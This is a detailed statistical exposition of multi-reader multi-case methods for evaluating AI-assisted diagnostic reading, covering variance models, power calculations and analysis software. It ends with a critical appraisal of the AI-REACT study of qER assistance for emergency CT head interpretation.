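Obuchowski and Rockette's method first reduces the readings to one accuracy figure for each reader in each condition, such as an AUC. Ten readers give 20 figures. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write the model for the figure θ̂ij, the estimated accuracy of reader j in condition i, as

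θ̂ij = μ + τi + Rj + (τR)ij + εij

| Term | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall average accuracy | None (fixed) |
| τi | Effect of the condition; the aided value minus the unaided one is the average gain from the AI | None (fixed) |
| Rj | How much better or worse reader j is than the average reader | σ²R |
| (τR)ij | How far the AI's effect on reader j differs from its average effect | σ²TR |
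| εij | Error from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency | σ²ε |

The interaction variance σ²TR equals half the variance of the readers' true gains. If σ²TR is 0.0002, true gains in AUC have a standard deviation of 0.02. With an average gain of 0.04, about 95% of readers would then have true gains between 0 and 0.08.

The errors εij are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the set happens to contain unusually hard fractures, every reader's accuracy drops in both conditions. The model describes this with three covariances, which measure how strongly two errors move together:

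| | Same condition | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same reader | σ²ε (the error's own variance) | Cov1 |
| Different readers | Cov2 | Cov3 |

Normally Cov2 is at least as large as Cov3, because two readers working under the same condition have more in common than two working under different conditions. An AI tool could widen the gap because all aided readers see the same output. When the software misses a fracture, they are likely to miss it together. The model assumes that Cov2 is the same in both conditions. An AI tool could make this untrue, but Cov2 affects the standard error of the gain only through the average of its two values.

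### Estimating the covariances from a single study

The covariances describe how accuracy would vary from one set of cases to another, but a study has only one set. Statisticians therefore estimate them by recalculating accuracy with different selections of those cases. The *jackknife* leaves out each case in turn and recalculates the accuracy of every reader in every condition. If removing a case raises most readers' AUCs, that case was hard for most of them, and their AUCs move together. The *bootstrap* creates many artificial case sets by drawing cases at random from the real set, so some appear more than once and others not at all.

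The *DeLong method* needs no resampling. It scores each diseased case by the share of disease-free cases that the reader rated lower. In the earlier example of six wrist radiographs, a reader rated the three fractures 80, 70 and 40 and the three intact wrists 60, 30 and 10, so the fractures' scores are 1, 1 and 2/3. The method also scores each disease-free case by the share of diseased cases rated higher. It then calculates the covariances from how closely the scores of different readers and conditions agree. According to the *MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025), DeLong suits only the AUC calculated directly from the ratings in a balanced, fully crossed study, whereas the jackknife works for any accuracy measure and design.

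### The standard error of the gain

The standard error follows from the model in a few steps. Take reader j's aided accuracy minus their unaided accuracy. The overall average μ and the reader's skill Rj appear in both figures, so they cancel. The variance of what remains is

Var(gain of one reader) = 2(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1)

The gains of two different readers are also correlated. Their two aided errors have covariance Cov2, and so do their two unaided errors. Each aided error also has covariance Cov3 with the other reader's unaided error, and these two terms enter with a minus sign:

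Cov(gains of two readers) = 2(Cov2 − Cov3)

Averaging over r readers divides the first quantity by r and multiplies the second by (r − 1)/r, which gives

Var(average gain) = (2/r)[σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

**Illustration.** In an invented study, ten readers interpret 200 cases twice and the AI raises their average AUC by 0.04. Let σ²TR = 0.0002, σ²ε = 0.0010, Cov1 = Cov2 = 0.0005 and Cov3 = 0.0003. Then

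(2/10)[0.0002 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 + 9 × 0.0002] = 0.0005

The standard error is the square root, 0.022. Dividing the gain by it gives t = 1.8, short of the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 5% level. A larger study would have a smaller standard error, but it matters what the researchers add:

| Readers | Cases | Standard error | t for a gain of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.022 | 1.8 |
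| 20 | 200 | 0.021 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.016 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.015 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0.020 | 2.0 |

Doubling the number of readers barely reduces the standard error, because the new readers interpret the same 200 cases. As r grows, the variance approaches 2(Cov2 − Cov3) = 0.0004, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.020 however many readers are added. Doubling the number of cases halves σ²ε and all three covariances, but it does not change σ²TR, because the AI would still help some readers more than others. With ten readers, the standard error would therefore approach 0.006 as the number of cases grew.

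The height of the floor depends on the gap between Cov2 and Cov3, which is 20% of σ²ε in the illustration. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 comparisons by Rockette and colleagues in which the gap ranged from −2% to 1.4%. If the gap in the illustration were 1%, doubling the readers would cut the standard error from 0.013 to 0.009. But those comparisons tested small technical changes, such as changes in image resolution and brightness, and all used the same 529 cases and two groups of six readers. In another study, which compared two kinds of MRI, the gap was 13%. An AI tool leaves the images unchanged but may change the readers' answers a lot, so a pilot with the actual software is a better guide than either the Rockette comparisons or the MRI study.

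### The F test and its degrees of freedom

In practice, analysts test the gain with an F statistic. For two conditions it is the square of t:

F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + r · max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

MS(T) is r/2 times the squared average gain, which is 0.008 in the illustration. MS(TR) is half the variance of the individual readers' observed gains, and its expected value in the illustration is 0.0005. With these values, F is 0.008/(0.0005 + 0.0020) = 3.2. The max( ) sets the covariance term to zero if the estimate of Cov2 is, by chance, smaller than the estimate of Cov3.

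The critical value depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which reflect how much information stands behind the variance estimate. With fewer of them, F has to be larger. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used r − 1, as if the uncertainty came only from the scatter among readers. In *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods* (2007), Hillis derived a replacement:

df = [MS(TR) + r · max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]² / [MS(TR)²/(r − 1)]

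This formula gives the illustration 225 degrees of freedom instead of 9. The p-value is 0.075, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.004 to 0.084. When the estimated Cov2 is below Cov3, the formula gives the original r − 1, as the online chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* explains.

The comparison of two kinds of MRI shows how much the degrees of freedom can affect the p-value. Van Dyke and colleagues had five radiologists look for aortic dissection on spin-echo and cine MRI in 114 patients, 45 of whom had a dissection. Statisticians have since used the data to demonstrate MRMC methods. The average AUC was 0.941 with spin-echo and 0.897 with cine. Hillis and Schartz report variance estimates that give a standard error of 0.021 for the difference and, by Hillis's formula, about 15 degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.052, but it would be about 0.10 with the original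 4 degrees of freedom.

The accuracy measure has an even larger effect. Smith and Hillis analysed the same readings in two other ways:

| Measure | Spin-echo minus cine | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC calculated directly from the ratings | 0.044 | −0.0004 to 0.088 | 0.052 |
| AUC of a smooth curve fitted to the ratings | 0.041 | −0.014 to 0.095 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity, counting "unsure" as positive | 9.8 points | 1.8 to 17.8 points | 0.020 |

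The fitted ROC curve gives one radiologist an AUC of 1 with spin-echo, and the software warns that an unfitted curve may be better for such data. The protocol should therefore specify the type of ROC curve and the variance method as well as the accuracy measure.

### Fixed and random readers and cases

Treating readers as *random* means regarding them as a sample from a larger group of clinicians. Treating them as *fixed* means drawing conclusions only about the people in the study. The same choice applies to cases, and in the illustration it has a large effect on the result:

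| Readers | Cases | Standard error | t | The gain applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.022 | 1.8 | Similar readers and similar patients |
| Fixed | Random | 0.021 | 1.9 | These ten readers and similar patients |
| Random | Fixed | 0.010 | 4.0 | Similar readers, but only these 200 cases |

With fixed cases, the variance is (2/r)(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3), or 0.0001. An ordinary paired t-test on the ten readers' gains estimates this same variance and gives a p-value of 0.003. That result shows only that other readers would probably benefit on these 200 cases. A different 200 might include fewer of the fractures that the software happens to find, so anyone deciding whether to use the tool on future patients needs the top row.

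In the MRI data, whether the difference is significant depends on whether readers and cases are treated as random or fixed. The p-value is 0.052 when both are random, about 0.02 when readers are fixed and about 0.04 when cases are fixed.

Hillis and Schartz still see uses for the narrower analyses. They suggest treating readers as fixed when a team cannot recruit the minimum of four. Treating cases as fixed may be reasonable for a secondary comparison, such as one between trainees and consultants, where a full analysis would have too little power. They ask researchers to state which population a result applies to and why, and complain that published papers often leave this out.

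### How much precision pairing adds

The formula also shows what researchers gain by using the same readers and cases in both conditions. Without the same readers, differences in skill no longer cancel, so σ²R enters the calculation. Suppose it is 0.0010, and each condition has ten readers and 200 cases:

| Readers in the two conditions | Cases in the two conditions | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
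| Same | Same | 0.00050 | 0.022 |
| Different | Same | 0.00074 | 0.027 |
| Same | Different | 0.00114 | 0.034 |
| Different | Different | 0.00134 | 0.037 |

The design in the bottom row needs 20 readers and 400 cases in total, yet its variance is 2.7 times that of the crossover. Pairing the cases reduces variance more than pairing the readers here, because differences in skill partly average out over ten readers, whereas a difficult set of cases lowers every reader's score.

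Hillis and Schartz make a similar comparison with the variances from the MRI study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a fully crossed study needs eight readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings. A study with separate readers for each technique needs 20 readers, about the same number of cases and 2,700 readings. For studies where pairing is impossible, *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for Multi-Reader Multi-test (MRMC)* (2023) extends the method to unequal groups of readers, using a comparison of 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean breast radiologists.

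A paired study can also lose its advantage in the analysis, as with the chi-square test in the prostate MRI crossover by Sun and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, a study of AI for finding blocked arteries in stroke, used an MRMC method for AUC, sensitivity and specificity. But it used the Mann–Whitney test for reading time, confidence and the percentage of correct answers. That test is meant for two independent groups and does not allow for shared readers or cases.

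### Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Gallas

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz took another route. An AUC belongs to a whole set of cases, so there is no AUC for a single patient. They used the jackknife to create a substitute, the *pseudovalue*. With c cases,

pseudovalue of case k = c × (AUC with all cases) − (c − 1) × (AUC without case k)

In the example of six wrists, the AUC is 8/9. Without the fracture rated 40, it would be 1, so that fracture's pseudovalue is 6 × 8/9 − 5 × 1 = 0.33. The easy fracture rated 80 has a pseudovalue of 1.17. The method then applies a standard analysis of variance to the pseudovalues, with readers, cases and conditions as factors.

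Hillis and colleagues showed that the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette methods, though they look very different, give the same F statistic if both use the jackknife and the same accuracy measure. The p-values also agree if both use Hillis's degrees of freedom. Hillis and Schartz treat Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz as a special case of Obuchowski–Rockette and prefer the Obuchowski–Rockette quantities, which are easier to interpret and have a firmer statistical basis.

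Gallas's *one-shot* method, from 2006, estimates the variance directly from the readings, without resampling or a model of the errors. It relies on the theory of *U-statistics*, which are averages over all possible combinations of observations. It is easiest to follow for sensitivity. Return to the 30 clinicians and 75 fractures, and pair each of the 2,250 readings with every reading, including itself. Suppose the clinicians also differ somewhat in skill:

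| Pair of readings | Number of pairs | Chance that both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A reading and itself | 2,250 | 0.800 |
| Same clinician, different fractures | 166,500 | 0.643 |
| Same fracture, different clinicians | 65,250 | 0.704 |
| Different clinicians and fractures | 4,828,500 | 0.640 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the number of pairs, is 0.640995. Subtracting 0.64, the square of the true sensitivity, leaves a variance of 0.000995, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the readings were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points. The calculation for the AUC works the same way but distinguishes more kinds of pair, because each comparison of ratings involves a diseased and a disease-free case.

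Hillis (2023) proved in *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods* that a recent version of the Obuchowski–Rockette method gives the same variance estimate as Gallas's method, before either applies its rule for avoiding negative variances. The two methods still differ in that rule and in their degrees of freedom. Gallas's method makes it easier to plan a study whose share of diseased cases differs from the pilot's, while the Obuchowski–Rockette method works with more accuracy measures, including the area under a fitted ROC curve.

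Statisticians check such methods by simulating thousands of studies in which the two conditions are equally accurate and counting how often the method finds a significant difference, which should be about 5% of the time. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, points out that the usual simulations make only the average AUCs equal and leave other differences that would not exist between identical tests. For example, an AI tool that helps half the readers and harms the other half may have no average effect, but it still changes individual readers' accuracy, unlike a tool that every reader ignores.

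### Yes-or-no answers

Some studies, especially in pathology, collect only yes-or-no answers rather than ratings. Song, Xu and Xiong, in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, compare six ways of analysing such data. Three are versions of the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette methods, applied to diseased cases for sensitivity and to disease-free cases for specificity. These are simple, but their confidence intervals can extend below 0% or above 100%. In the MRI data, the interval for sensitivity with spin-echo runs from 83% to just over 100%, and the software cuts it off at 100%.

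The bootstrap requires no model, but it needs enough readers and cases to represent their populations. It also fails if nearly every answer is right. If all readers find all the fractures, for example, every artificial case set also has a sensitivity of 100%, and the method wrongly estimates the uncertainty as zero. Gallas's method also avoids modelling assumptions, though its variance estimates can be less stable.

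The remaining option is a *generalised linear mixed model*, which Liu, Pantoja-Galicia and colleagues (2017) also developed for MRMC studies in *Generalized linear mixed models for multi-reader multi-case studies of diagnostic tests*. The version described by Song and colleagues models the log odds of a correct answer as the sum of a condition effect and random effects for readers, cases and their combinations. Converting log odds back to a probability always gives a value between 0% and 100%.

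Converting log odds to sensitivity is easy to get wrong. Suppose the average log odds of finding a fracture is 2 and the random effects together have a standard deviation of 1.5. Converting the 2 directly gives a sensitivity of 88%, which describes a typical reader with a typical fracture. Averaged over all readers and fractures, sensitivity is about 82%, because hard combinations of reader and fracture lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Song and colleagues warn that some investigators report the typical figure as if it were the average. The models can also fail to converge on an answer.

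*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the AUC, treating both readers and cases as random, and used mixed models for sensitivity and specificity.

Seungjae Lee, Sowon Jang and Woojoo Lee published another method for yes-or-no answers in 2026. It uses *conditional logistic regression*, which compares results within matched sets to remove the effect of whatever the members of a set share. With two conditions, one of its tests is equivalent to McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. If a radiologist finds 80 of 100 fractures unaided and 86 with the AI, gaining ten and losing four, McNemar's statistic is (10 − 4)²/(10 + 4) = 2.6, with a p-value of 0.11. A chi-square test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a p-value of 0.26.

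The *MRMCbinary* software (Lee and Lee, 2026) supports this method only for fully crossed studies. It can compare named readers with one another, but McNemar's test does not treat readers as a random sample. If the aim is to predict how the AI would affect other clinicians, the Obuchowski–Rockette and Gallas methods are more direct.

### Missing readings and small studies

A study planned as fully crossed may end up incomplete because readers skip cases or drop out. Excluding every case that lacks a reading keeps the analysis simple but can waste a lot of data. In the breast cancer slides that Olayinka analysed, only 5% of the possible readings were missing, but 679 of the 1,144 spots had readings from all five readers in both conditions, so excluding the rest would have discarded 41% of the spots.

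Olayinka instead fitted a Bayesian mixed model to the available readings. This uses all the data but may bias the results if readers tend to skip cases on which they would have done worse or better. There was some reason for concern, because 9% of the readings with the algorithm's suggestions were missing, compared with only 1.6% of those without them. When he recalculated the results assuming that the missing answers would have differed from the observed ones, the estimated difference between conditions stayed within half a percentage point of zero.

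The Obuchowski–Rockette method also has versions for some incomplete designs. For example, in the extreme split-plot layout, where every reader has their own cases, Cov2 and Cov3 are both zero. For small, fully crossed studies, *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* offers a Bayesian alternative. With only a few readers, though, any estimate of how much readers differ will be uncertain, and in a Bayesian model the choice of prior affects the results more.

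### Calculating power

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant gain if the true gain has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or more. Let d be the true gain they want to detect, c* the number of cases in the pilot study that supplied the variances, and c the number in the planned study. The calculation depends on

λ = (r d²/2) / {σ²TR + (c*/c)[σ²ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}

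λ is the squared ratio of the gain to its expected standard error. Software then finds the probability that an F statistic with this λ exceeds the critical value. As a rule of thumb, 80% power needs a true gain of at least 2.8 standard errors. The result must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 keeps the probability of falling below that threshold by chance to 20%. Studies with few readers need a larger multiple because they have fewer degrees of freedom.

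In the illustration, the ratio is only 1.8, so if the true gain were 0.04, the study would have had about 43% power. Keeping the same variances, the number of cases needed for 80% is roughly:

| Readers | Cases | Readings per reader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 575 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 470 | 940 |

Going from five readers to ten halves the number of cases needed and leaves the total number of readings about the same. Going from ten to twenty reduces the number of cases by about 100 but adds over 7,000 readings. Even with unlimited readers, the study would need about 390 cases.

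Hillis and Schartz used the variances from the MRI pilot study to calculate how many readers and cases are needed to detect an AUC difference of 0.05. Five readers need 213 cases, six need 170 and seven need 148, with the same ratio of diseased to disease-free patients as in the pilot (45 to 69). Three readers would not be enough even with 2,000 cases, because the AUC difference between techniques varies too much from one reader to another. With five readers, the requirement falls from 213 cases to 126 if readers are treated as fixed, or to 166 if cases are treated as fixed. A study meant to support conclusions about clinicians in general will be too small if its sample size is calculated with readers treated as fixed.

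### Choosing the inputs

Hillis and Schartz advise basing d on the smallest gain that would matter clinically, not simply on the gain seen in a pilot. The MRI study found a difference of 0.044, but its confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.088. If a smaller difference would still matter to patients, a study planned around 0.044 could easily miss it. If the required number of cases is impractical, researchers can plan to detect a larger gain, but the study may then end without a clear answer. An interval that includes both zero and a worthwhile gain does not show whether the AI helps. Recalculating power after the results are in adds nothing, because the confidence interval already shows which gains fit the data.

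The variances are harder to obtain, since few papers publish them. Without a pilot, researchers have to make an informed guess. For σ²TR, they can estimate the range w that contains the true gains of the middle 95% of readers, then calculate σ²TR as (w/3.92)²/2. A range of 0.10, for instance from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.08, gives 0.00033.

For the error variance of an AUC, Obuchowski proposed a formula. With n diseased cases, R disease-free cases for each diseased one, and a = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

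σ²ε = (0.0099/n) × exp(−a²/2) × [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8)/R]

For an AUC of 0.85 and 100 cases of each kind, the formula gives a variance of 0.00098, close to the 0.0010 in the illustration. For the MRI study it gives 0.00109, but the estimate from the data was 0.00080, so a team relying on the formula would have planned a larger study than necessary.

Published values need checking too. Rockette and colleagues reported estimates of σ²TR from 20 comparisons, but Hillis and Schartz noticed that 14 of the estimates were above 0.125, which is impossible if every reader's true AUC lies between 0.5 and 1, because the readers' gains could not vary that much. They suspect that Rockette and colleagues forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529. Dividing by 529 brings the values down to between 0.00013 and 0.00087.

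A study may need more cases to assess subgroups than to make its main comparison. For the image analysers its guidance covers, the FDA requires enough cases from important groups, such as patients with a related disease or images from a particular type of scanner, to estimate accuracy and its confidence interval in each. The agency also recommends that manufacturers submit the protocol for review before starting the study.

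### Non-inferiority margins

Some tools are meant to save time, and their makers want to show that accuracy does not suffer. A non-significant difference does not show this, because a very small study might find no difference and still have a 95% confidence interval for the gain from −0.10 to 0.10, which includes a large loss. In a *non-inferiority* study, researchers choose in advance a margin M, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that aided reading is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −M. *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* (2012) adapts MRMC analysis to non-inferiority and to *equivalence*, where the interval must also lie below +M.

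The interval in the illustration was −0.004 to 0.084. If the team had set a margin of 0.03 beforehand, they could conclude that the AI does not reduce the AUC by 0.03 or more, but not that it increases the AUC.

In the bell-curve model of reading described earlier, a reader with an AUC of 0.86 and a specificity of 84% has a sensitivity of 69%. If the AUC drops by 0.03 and specificity stays the same, sensitivity falls to about 63%, so the reader misses six more diagnoses for every 100 patients with the disease. Because a seemingly small loss in AUC can have this effect, the justification for the margin should include what the loss would mean for patients.

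To choose the sample size for a non-inferiority study, researchers replace d in the formula with the true gain they expect plus the margin. In Hillis and Schartz's example, the new test is 0.02 better than the old one and the margin is 0.03. The sum is 0.05, so seven readers again need 148 cases. If the two tests are equally accurate, the sum is only 0.03, and the same formula gives about 930 cases for seven readers. A non-inferiority study can therefore need far more cases than one designed to detect a moderate improvement. It also would not satisfy the FDA for the image analysers mentioned above, because the FDA requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance.

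### Software

Free programs carry out all of these calculations:

| Program | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MRMCaov | Obuchowski–Rockette | AUC, sensitivity and specificity, in R |
| Multireader sample size program | Obuchowski–Rockette | Power and sample size for five designs, without programming |
| iMRMC | Gallas | AUC and yes-or-no answers; from the FDA |
| MRMCbinary | Conditional logistic regression | Sensitivity and specificity in fully crossed studies, in R |
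| RJafroc | Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz | Studies in which readers mark lesions, in R |

MRMCaov is probably the most flexible software for analysis. According to its manual, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Variance*, it handles fully crossed, nested and partially paired designs, and can treat readers or cases as fixed or random. The data need one row per reading, with columns for the reader, condition, case, true disease status and rating. The output includes all the variance components, which researchers could publish to help others plan studies.

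For specificity, the program MRMCbinary reports the odds of a false positive, so an odds ratio above 1 for aided reading means specificity fell with the AI. An analyst who reads it like the sensitivity result would report a harm as a benefit.

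## One study from protocol to result: AI assistance for emergency CT head scans

Emergency doctors in the UK request over a million CT head scans a year and usually wait for a radiologist's report before acting on the scan. Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, tested whether an AI tool called qER helps clinicians read these scans more accurately. Their protocol, registry entry and supplementary tables are public, so readers can check the result against the plan.

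The Indian company Qure.ai developed qER using 300,000 scans from India and the United States. The software looks for bleeding inside the skull, skull fractures, infarcts (brain tissue that has died from lack of blood), mass effect (something pressing on the brain) and midline shift (the brain pushed past its centre line). It lists its findings and outlines them on the scan. Qure.ai supported the study through a National Health Service (NHS) award and employs three of the contributors.

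### The scans, the panel and the readers

*AI assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Fu, Novak and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan. The 150 scans were a stratified consecutive sample from one hospital trust in Oxford. The team went through the radiology reports of adult emergency patients in order and took every eligible scan until they had 90 with a critical abnormality and 60 without. They wanted at least ten scans showing each of nine critical abnormalities, five of which were types of bleeding.

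Two consultant neuroradiologists independently recorded which abnormalities each scan showed, and a third settled disagreements. This panel found a critical abnormality in 98 scans, compared with 90 in the original hospital reports, so it must have disagreed with those reports on at least eight scans. The panel judged only the CT images, so a stroke too recent to show on CT would count as no abnormality.

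The 30 readers came from four NHS trusts in England and Scotland. Fifteen were emergency doctors (five consultants, five registrars and five juniors), ten were general radiologists and five were radiographers. All of them looked at head scans in their normal work. The team excluded neuroradiologists and any non-radiologists with formal training in CT reporting.

After five practice scans, each reader had four weeks to read all 150 scans without the AI, in random order. After a two-week washout, the readers read them again with qER, in a new random order. If the second round also took four weeks, the average gap between readings of the same scan was about six weeks, though some gaps could have been little more than two weeks.

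### Planning for a gain of 0.05

The primary outcome was the change in readers' AUC for telling scans with any critical abnormality from scans with none. Fu and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05. They assumed an average AUC of 0.75, large differences between readers and a correlation of 0.35 between them. Under these assumptions, 30 readers would need at least 135 scans, 82 of them abnormal. They chose 150 to be safe. They analysed the results using the Obuchowski–Rockette method with Hillis's degrees of freedom, and treated both readers and scans as random.

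The readers' average unaided AUC was 0.883, much higher than the 0.75 the team had assumed. This made the planned gain of 0.05 more ambitious, because it would have to close more than two fifths of the gap to a perfect score instead of one fifth. The study was still large enough to detect a gain of that size. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.014, so a gain of 0.05 would have been about 3.6 standard errors, well above the 2.8 needed for 80% power.

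### The primary outcome and the three professions

The average AUC rose by 0.021 (95% CI −0.006 to 0.05; p = 0.13), according to Novak and colleagues' supplementary tables. The study therefore neither showed nor ruled out that qER improves discrimination, although the paper describes the AUC as unchanged.

| Readers | AUC, unaided to aided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 emergency doctors | 0.871 to 0.896 | 81.0% to 88.0% | 79.2% to 75.2% |
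| 10 general radiologists | 0.914 to 0.923 | 89.1% to 92.5% | 90.6% to 87.0% |
| 5 radiographers | 0.856 to 0.887 | 75.7% to 89.9% | 87.9% to 74.0% |
| All 30 | 0.883 to 0.904 | 82.8% to 89.8% | 84.5% to 78.9% |

Across all readers, the gain in sensitivity was clearly significant (p < 0.001) and the loss of specificity was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). Novak and colleagues interpret these changes as a threshold shift. They suggest that qER's marks prompted readers to look again, but that readers could not dismiss enough of the false ones. As a rough estimate from the bell-curve model of reading, lowering the threshold until specificity fell to 78.9% would by itself raise sensitivity from 82.8% to about 88%. The threshold shift could then account for about five of the seven points gained in sensitivity, leaving two for better discrimination.

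Only the emergency doctors had a significant gain in sensitivity (p = 0.001), and seniority made little difference among them. The supplement gives results for all 15 and for the ten registrars and consultants. These results imply that the five juniors had an average sensitivity of about 81% unaided and 87% aided, close to their seniors. The radiographers' sensitivity rose by 14 points and their specificity fell by the same amount, but both figures are very uncertain because there were only five radiographers.

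The paper's abstract concludes that emergency doctors with AI achieved sensitivity comparable to that of radiologists without it (88.0% versus 89.1%). But the study had no non-inferiority margin for this comparison, and the aided emergency doctors raised false alarms on 25% of the scans without a critical abnormality, compared with 9% for the unaided radiologists. A summary box in the paper makes the stronger claim that AI significantly improved emergency doctors' diagnostic accuracy to levels comparable to general radiologists', but their AUC did not improve significantly (p = 0.2).

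### Results by abnormality

Readers also recorded which of the nine abnormalities they saw. The table below sorts these by how far qER's stand-alone sensitivity exceeded that of the unaided readers:

| Abnormality | Scans | qER alone | Readers unaided | Readers aided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural bleeding | 34 | 82.4% | 48.1% | 67.8% | +19.8 |
| Subarachnoid bleeding (around the brain's surface) | 41 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 84.4% | +26.8 |
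| Infarct | 27 | 88.9% | 60.1% | 74.5% | +14.4 |
| Skull fracture | 22 | 72.7% | 57.0% | 69.8% | +12.9 |
| Midline shift | 17 | 94.1% | 83.3% | 91.2% | +7.8 |
| Intraventricular bleeding (in the brain's fluid-filled spaces) | 20 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 59.7% | +4.7 |
| Extradural bleeding | 13 | 69.2% | 63.8% | 68.5% | +4.6 |
| Bleeding within the brain tissue | 33 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 65.2% | −2.9 |
| Mass effect | 48 | 28.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | +6.6 |

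Apart from mass effect, readers improved most on the findings where the software was much better than they were, and little or not at all on the others. Readers also seem to have accepted some of the software's false positives. The software wrongly reported an infarct on 30% of the scans without one, and the readers' specificity for infarcts fell from 89.6% to 84.5%.

With qER, the general radiologists' sensitivity for bleeding within the brain tissue fell from 81.7% to 72.3% (p < 0.001), perhaps because they trusted software that missed two in five of these bleeds. Their sensitivity for bleeding of any type rose slightly, from 93.9% to 95.4%, so they probably still saw blood on most of these scans but recorded a different type. Mislabelling a bleed matters less than missing it, but it can still affect treatment.

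Mass effect is the exception, because readers improved at detecting it even though the software detected it poorly, with an AUC of 0.604. A mark on a nearby bleed may have led them to notice the pressure the bleed was causing. The software's reported sensitivity of 28.6% may also be wrong. That value is impossible with 48 scans, since finding 13 of them gives 27.1% and finding 14 gives 29.2%.

The supplement's confidence intervals for qER alone are also too narrow. For extradural bleeding, the sensitivity interval is 61% to 77%, which would be about right for 150 scans with such bleeding. Only 13 scans showed it, and qER detected nine of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 42% to 87%.

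For bleeding of any type, readers' sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 91.6%, while specificity fell only from 94.6% to 93.1%, a change that could be due to chance. This is better evidence of improved discrimination than anything in the primary analysis. The AUC for bleeding also rose, from 0.853 to 0.956, but that increase is suspect. The radiologists' unaided AUC was reported as 0.842, although they found 93.9% of the bleeds with a specificity of 97.3%. An ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate increases, so a curve through that point must have an area of at least 0.939 × 0.973, or about 0.91.

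The way readers rated the scans may be part of the problem. The protocol asked for a confidence score out of 10 for each positive diagnosis, not a rating of suspicion for every scan. A reader who nearly reported a bleed and one who saw nothing unusual would both have answered no, so the ratings don't show how suspicious readers were of the scans they called clear. Novak and colleagues themselves warn that AUCs calculated from confidence can be misleading for comparing groups of readers with each other or with the software.

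### What the fixed order leaves open

Every reader used qER in the second round, so any period effect is mixed with the effect of the AI. Readers may have improved with practice. There may also have been a prevalence effect, in which readers called more scans positive the second time because two thirds of the 150 scans they had just seen were abnormal. That would fit the overall results.

The results by abnormality suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Practice or a general expectation of disease should have raised sensitivity for most abnormalities, including bleeding within the brain tissue. Neither is likely to produce gains that match the software's strengths so closely. The AI therefore probably caused much of the change, but the study cannot show how many of the seven points are due to it. A randomised crossover was feasible, since a Korean study of software for detecting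 bleeding on head CT, *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, used one with nine readers.

The time saving is harder to attribute to the AI. Average reading time fell from 192 seconds per scan to 173 with the AI, but by the time they used it, readers also knew the viewing software, the questions and perhaps some of the scans. There is no breakdown of reading times, like the one by abnormality, to help separate these causes. University of Glasgow's *ACCEPT* describes a separate, ongoing cluster-randomised trial, at hospitals in the same four trusts, of whether qER shortens the wait for reports by moving urgent scans up the queue.

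### From the study to 1,000 patients

In the study set, the average reader found about seven more of the 98 abnormal scans with qER and raised about three more false alarms on the other 52. That looks like a good exchange, but only because two thirds of the scans were abnormal. To estimate what would happen among N patients of whom a share p have a critical abnormality, the calculation is

abnormal scans found = N × p × sensitivity

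false alarms = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 10%, there are 100 abnormal scans and 900 others:

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans found | 83 | 90 |
| Abnormal scans missed | 17 | 10 |
| False alarms | 140 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 32% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The AI would help readers find about seven more abnormal scans, but they would also raise about 50 more false alarms. Seven false alarms for each extra abnormal scan may be acceptable if a false alarm only means that a radiologist looks at the scan sooner. The burden is much greater if it means a night in hospital or a transfer to a neurosurgical unit.

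These counts are uncertain even if readers behave in practice as they did in the study. The confidence interval for sensitivity corresponds to between three and 11 more abnormal scans found, and the one for specificity to between one and 99 more false alarms. The balance also changes with prevalence:

| Prevalence | More abnormal scans found per 1,000 | More false alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
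| 5% | 3 or 4 | 53 |
| 10% | 7 | 50 |
| 20% | 14 | 45 |
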